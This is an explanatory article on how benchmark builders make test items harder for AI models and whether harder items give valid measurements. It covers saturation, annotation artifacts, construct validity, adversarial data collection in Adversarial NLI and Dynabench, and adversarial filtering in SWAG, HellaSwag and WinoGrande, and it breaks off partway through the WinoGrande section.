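# Example difficulty and benchmark validity: adversarial data collection, dataset cartography and controlling for difficulty

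## What makes a test item hard, and what makes a benchmark valid

A benchmark is a set of test items for comparing AI models. Each item has an answer that counts as correct, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Models have reached near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, so benchmark builders have looked for harder items. Some use adversarial data collection, in which people write questions while a current model answers them, and keep the questions the model gets wrong. Others use a model to find the hard items in an existing set, for example through dataset cartography, which charts how a model's answer to each item changes over the course of training. Both methods can produce lower scores, but it is less clear that they produce better measurements, because an item can be hard for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

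### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number. They take the five best models on a benchmark, subtract the fifth score ($s_5$) from the best ($s_1$), and divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The saturation index is then

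$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. On a benchmark of 10,000 items where the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index is 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If the fifth model scored 80%, the index would be about 0.002.

Of the 60 text benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of items grows, but the index replaces that number with its square root, so 10,000 items count as 100. With the full count, the benchmark in the example would have an index of almost zero. When they recalculated the index with the full count, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking from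 less to more saturated is therefore fairly reliable, but the finding that nearly half the benchmarks reach 0.7 depends heavily on this one setting. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at the same low level.

Developers act as though some older tests are no longer useful. *MMLU*, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, was the standard exam for language models for years, and several models now score above 90% on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported *MMLU* score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though a developer may also drop a test because of cost or marketing. Replacements also saturate quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that were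 meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months.

Making a benchmark bigger is an expensive way to distinguish strong models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, compare two improvements that each remove a twentieth of a model's errors. A few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Every model would pass most of those items, so they wouldn't help determine which model is better. An item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the model taking it, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates, so the most informative items for strong models are hard ones.

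Saturation is not a problem if the benchmark was a good test of some ability, because near-perfect scores then mean that models have the ability and builders can move on. But a model can also get a near-perfect score without having the ability.

### Cues that give away the answer

Many of the experiments on this problem use natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, then "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true (contradiction). These examples come from the instructions for SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015, for which crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. MultiNLI,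 a later dataset with more varied texts, was collected in much the same way.

Nobody can do natural language inference properly without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of words. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

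The crowd workers had left clues to the labels, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. A worker can quickly contradict a caption by adding "not" or "nobody", or write a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or cause, which also makes the sentence longer. Some of the clues probably come from the instructions, since *animal* and *outdoors* are among the words that most strongly indicate entailment in SNLI, and both appear in the example with the dogs.

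Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into the items their classifier had got right without the premise ("Easy") and the rest ("Hard"). The best of three full NLI systems scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part, so the overall score clearly overstated the system's ability. But I would not attribute the whole drop to artifacts. Items with a wrong answer key are also more likely to end up in the Hard part, because the usual clues suggest a different label from the one in the key.

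Deleting the Easy items is an imperfect fix. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new clue to the label. The deleted items were also valid, since a system that understands English should know that a dog is an animal. The problem was the mix of items in the dataset. Artifacts can also come from sources other than hurried crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in NLI data that language models had written.

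### Why a model fails an item

Difficulty is how likely test-takers are to fail an item, so it depends on who takes the test. Exam designers traditionally estimate it by trying items out on a representative sample of students, so *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) asks how difficult a question is "and for whom". An item's difficulty can differ sharply between people and AI models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt.

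A model may fail an NLI item because the item needs more of the ability being tested than the model has. For example, "No one except Ana's brother knew the code" entails "Ana did not know the code", but the model has to handle a negation and an exception together to label the pair correctly.

An item can also be hard because it is of a rare kind. For example, "The opener went for a duck" entails "The opener scored no runs". This is easy for anyone who reads cricket reports, but hard for a model that has seen very few of them.

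The item may also be hard only because of a quirk in the one model tested. A model that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction will label "The man is asleep" and "The man is not awake" as contradictory, but a model trained differently can label the pair correctly.

Finally, the item may be defective. SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, labels "Lacks depth" as positive. Other items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes.

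All these cases look the same on a score sheet, as one wrong answer. The boundaries between them are also loose, since a quirk that most models share starts to look like a missing ability. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) examined whether the course of training reveals more. Working mainly with image classifiers, they deliberately created different kinds of hardness by mislabeling 10% of the examples, making some subgroups rare, and mixing photographs with much simpler images of handwritten digits. A common measure of hardness, how late in training the network learns an example, separated these kinds poorly because the network learned many of the photographs at the same pace as the mislabeled examples.

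Maini and colleagues then trained the network on a second half of the data and tracked which examples from the first half it forgot. It forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it kept the complex ones. This further experiment was needed to tell the three kinds apart, and it worked at least in small networks with planted errors.

Confusing the kinds of difficulty can change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in *GSM8K*, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. When good models already score around 95%, bad items may account for a large share of their remaining errors.

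### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers. They cannot observe an ability such as reading comprehension directly, only people's answers to items, and they call the unobserved ability a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the ability the test is supposed to measure. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it matters for AI because users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

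In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same items can support one claim and fail to support another. He names two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores depend on something besides the ability, which can raise or lower them. For example, needlessly hard prose in a science exam lowers the scores of poor readers who know the science (construct-irrelevant difficulty), while clues in the wording or format let people answer correctly without the knowledge (construct-irrelevant easiness).

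Annotation artifacts are a clear case of irrelevant easiness. Removing easy items to eliminate these artifacts can cause the other two problems. The benchmark replaces irrelevant easiness with irrelevant difficulty if the surviving items are mostly quirks and defects, and it underrepresents the ability if the common, well-understood cases are gone. A benchmark with no rare items is also too narrow, but one made up mostly of them no longer resembles the task as it ordinarily occurs.

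As Messick notes, people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, whether the cricket item belongs in a benchmark depends on whether the builders claim to test reasoning or knowledge of all varieties of English.

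Poor writing is a less debatable source of irrelevant difficulty. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice items for flaws, compares items with two or more writing flaws to the rest using item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and item difficulty together from which items each test-taker answered correctly. In all four datasets that allowed the comparison, the flawed items were harder for models. On *MMLU* their difficulty was −0.14, against −0.37 for the rest, on a scale where higher means harder. The comparison does not prove that the flaws caused the difference, and in one of the datasets 96% of the items had two or more flaws, leaving few others to compare them with.

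Underrepresentation is harder to fix when a benchmark is meant to measure something very broad. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no finite dataset can represent "general" language understanding or vision, and that famous benchmarks with this aim largely used whatever tasks their builders had at hand. Making the items harder doesn't fix this, because the selection of tasks is still arbitrary.

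*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on current practice. Twenty-nine experts coded the 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, out of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

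Both of Messick's threats appear in the review. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can cause a model that knows the answer to fail. Others reuse questions from *AIME*, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. These questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

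These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the review excludes benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. The 53.4% is also generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues found some weakness in nearly every paper.

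### Two routes to harder items

Benchmark builders can look for difficult items by having people write them or by using a model to select them. On the Dynabench platform, annotators write items meant to fool a target model. In adversarial filtering, builders discard the items that a model answers correctly. With data maps, they sort items by how confident a model is in the labeled answer during training and how much that confidence varies.

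Researchers disagree about whether a model's failure on an item chosen to make it fail is evidence about the ability being tested, and what else one has to know about the item before treating it as evidence. Those who favor collecting items that fool the model see its failures as the best guide to what it still cannot do. Those who map the data expect hard items to include both useful and mislabeled ones, and want to sort them. Bowman and Dahl deny that difficulty ensures validity and would rather improve how builders design, label and size their test sets. Others would measure the difficulty of every item and compare models at equal difficulty.

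## Building benchmarks by having people fool current models

One argument for adversarial data collection is that the items in a fixed test stay the same while models change, so a model that has learned the test's clues keeps earning credit for them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, proposed having people probe the model directly. Someone who sees a model's answers can look for whatever it currently gets wrong and change tactics once it improves.

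Several of the same researchers later built Dynabench, a web platform for this kind of testing, at Facebook's AI lab (now Meta AI). Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) compares the method to an oral exam. A student can pass a written exam by memorizing facts, but that won't help much when an examiner asks unexpected, probing questions.

The same reasoning applies to annotation artifacts. In a well-known dataset of questions about pictures, "2" is often the right answer to "how many", so a model can score well without using the picture. Annotators who notice a model doing this can easily write questions that it gets wrong. Once those questions are in the training data, guessing "2" stops working, and the annotators can look for another weakness.

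In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue that a model's worst performance is much more interesting than its average, because systems in critical settings must also handle the worst cases. They therefore want to measure how often people fool a model. Meta AI calls this rate a better indicator of quality than static benchmarks. It also holds that the process "cannot saturate", because a new round can begin whenever models correctly handle the items that fooled their predecessors.

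### How a round works

In Adversarial NLI, a crowd worker saw a passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct" (entailment), and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model might misjudge. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. Given the entailment label, the worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name.

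The model answered immediately, with a probability for each label. If it chose the target label, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. The model labelled the goose item neutral, so the worker succeeded. Successful workers also explained why they thought the model had failed. This worker suspected that "believed" had made the sentence look ambiguous.

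A worker can also "fool" a model by writing a bad item, so other people checked the items that fooled the model. Nie and colleagues kept an item if two verifiers agreed with the writer's label. If they disagreed, a third broke the tie, and Nie and colleagues discarded items on which the writer and verifiers still differed. Writers earned a bonus only for items that passed.

At the end of each round, the researchers built the development and test sets (for tuning and final scoring) only from confirmed failures. The training set also included items the model got right, which nobody had checked. Some writers' items appeared only in the test set, so that a model could not score better by learning those writers' habits. The researchers then trained a new model on the enlarged data, and workers tried to fool it with new passages.

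### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The first target model was BERT, a 2018 language model, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues used several versions of RoBERTa, a stronger successor, and picked one at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single version.

| Round | Target model | Passages | Items | Model disagreed with writer | Confirmed failures | Mean tries |
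|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | about 19,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa copies | Wikipedia | about 47,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa copies, trained on more data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | about 103,000 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The models became harder to fool, and writers needed nearly twice as many tries. The rate at which writers fooled them rose slightly in round 3, when the researchers added new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages it fell further, to 6.9%.

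Verification mattered more as the models improved. Verifiers confirmed the writer's label in 62% of the apparent model failures in round 1, but in only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. Without verification, roughly half of the items in the later test sets would have been doubtful.

The resulting tests were hard. The first target model gets every item in its own round's test set wrong by construction, but other models scored poorly too. A RoBERTa model trained on all the available data scored 92.6% on SNLI but 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds, where guessing gets 33%. Kiela and colleagues report that GPT-3, a much larger model that wasn't used in the collection, scored barely above chance. Some of the difficulty may come from the premises rather than from fooling a model. SNLI's premises are short picture captions, and Nie and colleagues deliberately used longer passages that they expected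 to be harder.

To find out which weaknesses the writers were exploiting, Nie and colleagues classified 500 items from each round by the type of inference involved. Reasoning about numbers and dates appeared in 38% of items in round 1 but only 10% in round 3, while reliance on outside facts rose from 53% to 63%. This is consistent with writers abandoning a weakness once training has repaired it, although the new kinds of text in round 3 may also have contributed. An expert judged only 3% to 4% of the items ambiguous or debatable. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later coded all three development sets by hand in finer detail in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020).

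The procedure was less successful at removing artifacts. A model trained only on the hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the new tests, so the old clues no longer worked. But when Nie and colleagues also trained a hypothesis-only model on the new data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% in the three rounds, so the writers had evidently left new clues. In rounds 2 and 3, a model that was also given the passage scored less than three points higher. Nie and colleagues take this small gap as a sign that the tests are hard, but it also means that clues in the hypotheses could account for most of the full model's advantage over guessing.

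### Dynabench

Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020 with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In sentiment analysis, an annotator might praise a restaurant by writing that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon, hoping the model would label the review negative.

Kiela and colleagues report a validated error rate for each task, which is the share of examples where other people confirmed that the model had failed. It was 33% for inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. They conclude that language processing is far from solved. The inference figure cannot describe the whole inference dataset, because the three rounds of Adversarial NLI supply all but about 1,000 of its 170,294 examples and had a validated error rate of 9.5%. The 33% probably covers only the fourth round.

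A fooling rate also depends on the annotators. The hate speech project employed trained analysts, while the Adversarial NLI project used crowd workers. Kiela and colleagues expect expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowd workers. Nie and colleagues note that a lower rate indicates a better model only if the annotators are equally good and the passages equally difficult. This makes it hard to apply Meta AI's claim that the rate is the better measure, since annotators also gain experience, and their pay and instructions may change.

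The fooling rate describes the model that people attacked, under the conditions of the attack. The examples they collect form a fixed test for other models, with no annotator adapting to those models. The oral-exam argument supports the fooling rate much better than it supports the fixed test. Bowman and Dahl go further and argue that test sets collected this way cannot serve as benchmarks.

### Objections and replies

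Kiela and colleagues address several objections and concede that writing to fool a model can produce unnatural text. One remedy is to give annotators a real sentence to edit. In the sentiment project, annotators who started from a sentence in a review produced more varied language than those who started from nothing. Kiela and colleagues would also combine adversarial items with ordinary, preferably natural ones, so that an evaluation covers both the average and the worst case. This is a more modest proposal than replacing static benchmarks with a fooling rate.

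They also consider that the process might go in circles, with annotators concentrating on a model's latest weakness while each new model forgets what earlier ones had learned. They propose testing models on every round, as software developers keep their old tests when they write new ones, and on good static test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. With this precaution, they expect that annotators will eventually expose every bias and that developers can then fix it.

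To reduce dependence on a single target model, Kiela and colleagues recommend attacking a group of models with different architectures. The fourth inference round used two such models. They say they cannot account for models that do not exist yet, and assume that a group of good current models is a reasonable substitute. If future models fail in quite different ways, the collected items may miss their weaknesses.

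A benchmark that keeps changing also makes it harder to compare results over time. Kiela and colleagues point out that researchers already accept this in machine translation, where an annual competition uses new test sets. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues address the problem in *Dynaboard* by having developers submit the model itself, which the platform runs in the cloud. The platform can then evaluate older models on newer test sets.

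Finally, the method is expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for a validated SNLI example and $0.64 for one from MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues expect the price to rise as models improve, but think the method could still be good value if the benchmarks last longer.

Facebook later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. By then, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. Its main use then shifted, and in 2023 it hosted the leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of challenges about data quality, as Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes. In one challenge, participants had to decide which training dataset to buy based on limited information. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* still lists dynamic adversarial data collection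 among the approaches its working group promotes, but each new round needs funding, even if the process cannot saturate in principle.

### Adversarial data for training

How well adversarial items work as a test is a separate question from how well they work as training data. A set may be too lopsided to score models fairly and still improve a model a great deal when used for training. Much of the evidence that researchers cite for or against adversarial collection concerns training, so it provides little direct evidence about validity.

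Nie and colleagues replaced part of a model's SNLI and MultiNLI training data with Adversarial NLI data, keeping the total amount the same. Accuracy on Adversarial NLI's round-1 development set rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, while accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 93.2% to 93.3%. Because Adversarial NLI's training set also contains many items that did not fool the model, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the items that did.

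Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomized study with 984 crowd workers, of whom 741 wrote questions. One group tried to fool a BERT model, a second tried to fool ELECTRA, another language model, and a third wrote questions without a model. All groups saw the same passages, taken from the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions about each. Workers earned 75 cents per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it answered incorrectly.

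For each target model, Kaushik and colleagues then made three training sets. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those three, the second included three random questions from the BERT group, and the third included three random questions from the group without a model. The sets were therefore the same size and covered the same passages. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on them and repeated each experiment ten times.

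Adversarial training data generally helped on adversarial tests. Earlier researchers had collected one of these tests by attacking RoBERTa. On that test, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary data. On 12 other question-answering datasets, ordinary training data was mostly better. For BERT, it was significantly better on nine of them. On a biomedical dataset, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary data and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. A notable exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

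The random selection of questions from the adversarial group usually made better training data than the questions that had fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Errors in the answer key may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions and more errors may have survived among those that seemed to fool the model.

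The incentive also changed what people asked about. In the development set from the group without a model, 148 questions began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers asked about them less. A test with so few questions about dates gives little information about how a model handles them, which is the construct underrepresentation Messick warned about.

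Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was not enough. They collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten passages. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, about 7,000 of which remained after other workers checked the labels.

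Wallace and colleagues and five other researchers wrote about 1,000 test items on the same ten passages without a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, a model trained on data from the group with the changing model made 26% fewer errors on the test than one trained on ordinary data. The model trained on the adversarial data scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other, while people scored 93.2%. The adversarial data was also more varied, with more complex sentences and fewer known artifacts.

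The advantage was smaller for a model that nobody had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer model, on the same data, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with data collected against the changing model. On two outside inference tests, the choice among the three training datasets made almost no difference.

Differences in what they tested explain most of the apparent conflict between Kaushik and colleagues, who found that adversarial data hurts, and Wallace and colleagues, who found that it helps. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data and tested mainly on other datasets. Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data ahead at first, and adversarial data was no better on other datasets even after 20 rounds. Adversarial data helped on new questions about passages for which the model had seen roughly 700 training items each.

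The number of rounds is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the two studies' results. In Wallace and colleagues' study, even the group facing an unchanging model eventually produced better training data than the group without a model. The studies also used different tasks, and Wallace and colleagues had at least three people check every item. Careful checking and many items per passage may have mattered as much as retraining the model. Neither study showed that adversarial collection makes a model better at language tasks in general.

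### When more rounds stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far such a loop could get under favorable conditions. They assume that annotators find all of a model's errors and that a perfect model exists. Developers, however, can only train a model to within some small error rate $\epsilon$ on whatever data they have. After each round $t$, the new data is a mixture of the initial data $D_0$ and the errors of every model so far. If every part has the same weight, this is

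$$D_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+2}\left(D_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t} E_i\right)$$

Here $E_i$ is the distribution of items that model $i$ gets wrong. The final answer to an item is the majority vote of all the models.

If training were perfect ($\epsilon = 0$), three rounds would be enough. Each model would avoid every mistake its predecessors had made, so no two models would be wrong about the same item, and a majority vote of the three would always be right.

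When training is imperfect, two models can make the same mistake, but this is rare. Suppose the initial data matches the original distribution. The first model is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of items. Those items make up half of the next mixture, and the second model is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of that mixture, so it repeats at most a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the first model's mistakes. Both are therefore wrong on at most $2\epsilon^2$ of all items. Adding the other pairs among the first three models gives a total of at most $11\epsilon^2$. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the majority vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

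Further rounds may bring no further improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, the error in some cases stays above $\epsilon^2/8$ no matter how many rounds one runs. This happens because each earlier set of errors makes up a smaller part of the mixture as it grows, so a model can fail on old items again and still do well overall. Kiela and colleagues worried about this cycle, and it can happen even though the mixture keeps the data from every round.

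The result concerns the worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations with SNLI and a set of small photographs. They kept only the items that one model had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In both datasets, the majority vote's error stopped falling before it reached zero.

Wrong or arbitrary labels make the problem worse because no model can learn to predict a random label, so annotators find the same mislabeled items round after round. If the share of such items is larger than $\epsilon$, they can become a substantial part of the data. Human verification should reduce this problem, but it won't remove items on which the verifiers make the same mistake.

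Shirali and colleagues also describe a more elaborate design, in which the organizers run three loops of three rounds each and combine the resulting models. This lowers the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$, but it takes nine rounds of annotation.

The theory is pessimistic in holding $\epsilon$ fixed. In practice, developers also switch to better models between rounds, as Nie and colleagues did when they replaced BERT with RoBERTa. The theory also does not account for the limited data in real projects, so it does not contradict the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after many rounds. Those gains may have come from training on more varied items.

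### A difficulty gate in 2026

Current benchmarks often use a simpler version of the method, in which writers have to produce questions that a model gets wrong, but nobody retrains the model. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-written questions, screened submissions against leading models. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for 413 open-ended business tasks, which 47 experts based on cases from their own work in Europe. A task might involve a dismissal in Germany, and a good answer would have to mention consulting the works council.

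Each expert wrote a question and a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first checked the pair for problems, such as a question that revealed points on the checklist. The pair then had to pass what Arnal and colleagues call the difficulty gate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered the question, and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 compared the answer with the checklist. If the answers covered more than 60% of the points on average over five runs, the expert had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Passing the gate took about 30 attempts per item.

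Other experts then graded the answers of six stronger models. An answer solved a task if it covered at least 60% of the checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 51.3% and Mistral Large, in last place, 18.4%, so the benchmark separates these models well. Fable 5 fell to second place on the 100 tasks that were hardest for Haiku.

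Passing the gate does not show why an item is hard. An expert can get past it by writing a question that requires better judgment, or by adding checklist points that a good answer need not include. Thirty rewrites give the expert many chances to do the latter, perhaps without noticing. In Adversarial NLI, other people checked whether the writer's label was right, whereas EuroExec's two-stage pipeline relied on models for its checks.

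Arnal and colleagues report that human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 tasks, according to graders who did not know who had written the answers. But the experts had also written the questions and the checklists. Answers from experts who had never seen the checklists would be a much better test of whether the points on them belong in a good answer.

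## Selecting hard items with a model: adversarial filtering and dataset cartography

The experts who wrote EuroExec needed about 30 attempts to write one item that a small model got wrong. Builders who already have a large pool of items can instead use a model to find the hard ones, through adversarial filtering or dataset cartography. Overlapping teams at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI developed most of this work between 2018 and 2022, and their later results cast doubt on some of the earlier ones.

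### SWAG and machine-written wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a multiple-choice test of common sense built from video captions. Each item gives the beginning of an event and four possible endings. In one item, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. She is more likely to set her fingers on the keys next than to sit on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

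The right ending came from the video's actual next caption. People who write wrong endings tend to leave annotation artifacts, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. But machine-written text also has a recognizable style, and the filter was meant to remove the endings that showed it.

In each round, the program split the items at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and applied it to the other 20%. Each item had nine wrong endings at a time, and the program replaced up to two that the classifier had easily identified as generated with others from the pool that it rated as more likely to be real. The next round used a new random split, so that no part of the dataset stayed easy. Over many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

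These classifiers were deliberately simple. They used features such as the length of an ending, how predictable its words were and which common words it contained. None of these should determine what happens next in a video, so the filter targeted clues irrelevant to common sense. Crowd workers then removed items with bad endings. People answered 88% of the finished items correctly, while the best models at the time scored below 60%.

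### Why HellaSwag needed a better writer

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings without the preceding events, it scored 74.8%. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT had largely learned to recognize machine-written text, using clues that the simple classifiers had missed. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already questioned whether high scores on SWAG and similar tests show that a system has common sense.

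Adversarial filtering needs convincing candidates as well as a strong filter. When Zellers and colleagues used BERT to filter endings generated by SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because the pool contained too few endings that could pass as human-written. When the endings came from GPT, OpenAI's first large language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. BERT's accuracy after filtering was about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since a longer text gives GPT more chances to make a revealing mistake. But people also struggled with short endings, and at first got only 60% right on the video captions. Many of the generated endings were plausible, so workers spent several rounds replacing the ones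 that seemed realistic. This raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%, but also made the items easier for BERT.

People scored 95.6% on the finished dataset of 70,000 items, while the largest version of BERT scored 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues estimated that closing this gap through more pretraining alone would take over 100,000 years on a single graphics processor. They expected that models might also succeed by finding new spurious patterns, in which case a new version of the dataset would be needed.

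In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found that this had at least partly happened. They repeated the endings-only test with ten newer models, without training them on HellaSwag. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored about 87% with the full items and 65% with only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same when the context was removed, and all ten models answered 18% of the items correctly without it.

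The wrong endings explain much of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 85.1% of the items as having a thoroughly implausible wrong ending, and Chizhov and colleagues checked a sample of its annotations against human ones. In one such ending, the recommended car seats are made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". BERT could not reliably reject such endings in 2019, but newer models can.

The 68% figure is easy to misread because it includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, and because a model that can pick the right ending by its style may also be able to infer it from the context. The context still raised OLMo 2's score by about 22 points. Even so, a test is weak evidence of common sense if a model can score 65% on it without reading the question.

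### WinoGrande and AFLite

SWAG's method works only for tasks where a program can generate wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), a more general version that needs less computation and discards whole items.

WinoGrande is a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", it is the suitcase. Experts wrote the original questions in such pairs so that word associations would not reveal the answers, but models were already scoring around 90% on a variant of the test. For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote 77,000 new questions of this kind. Other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed.

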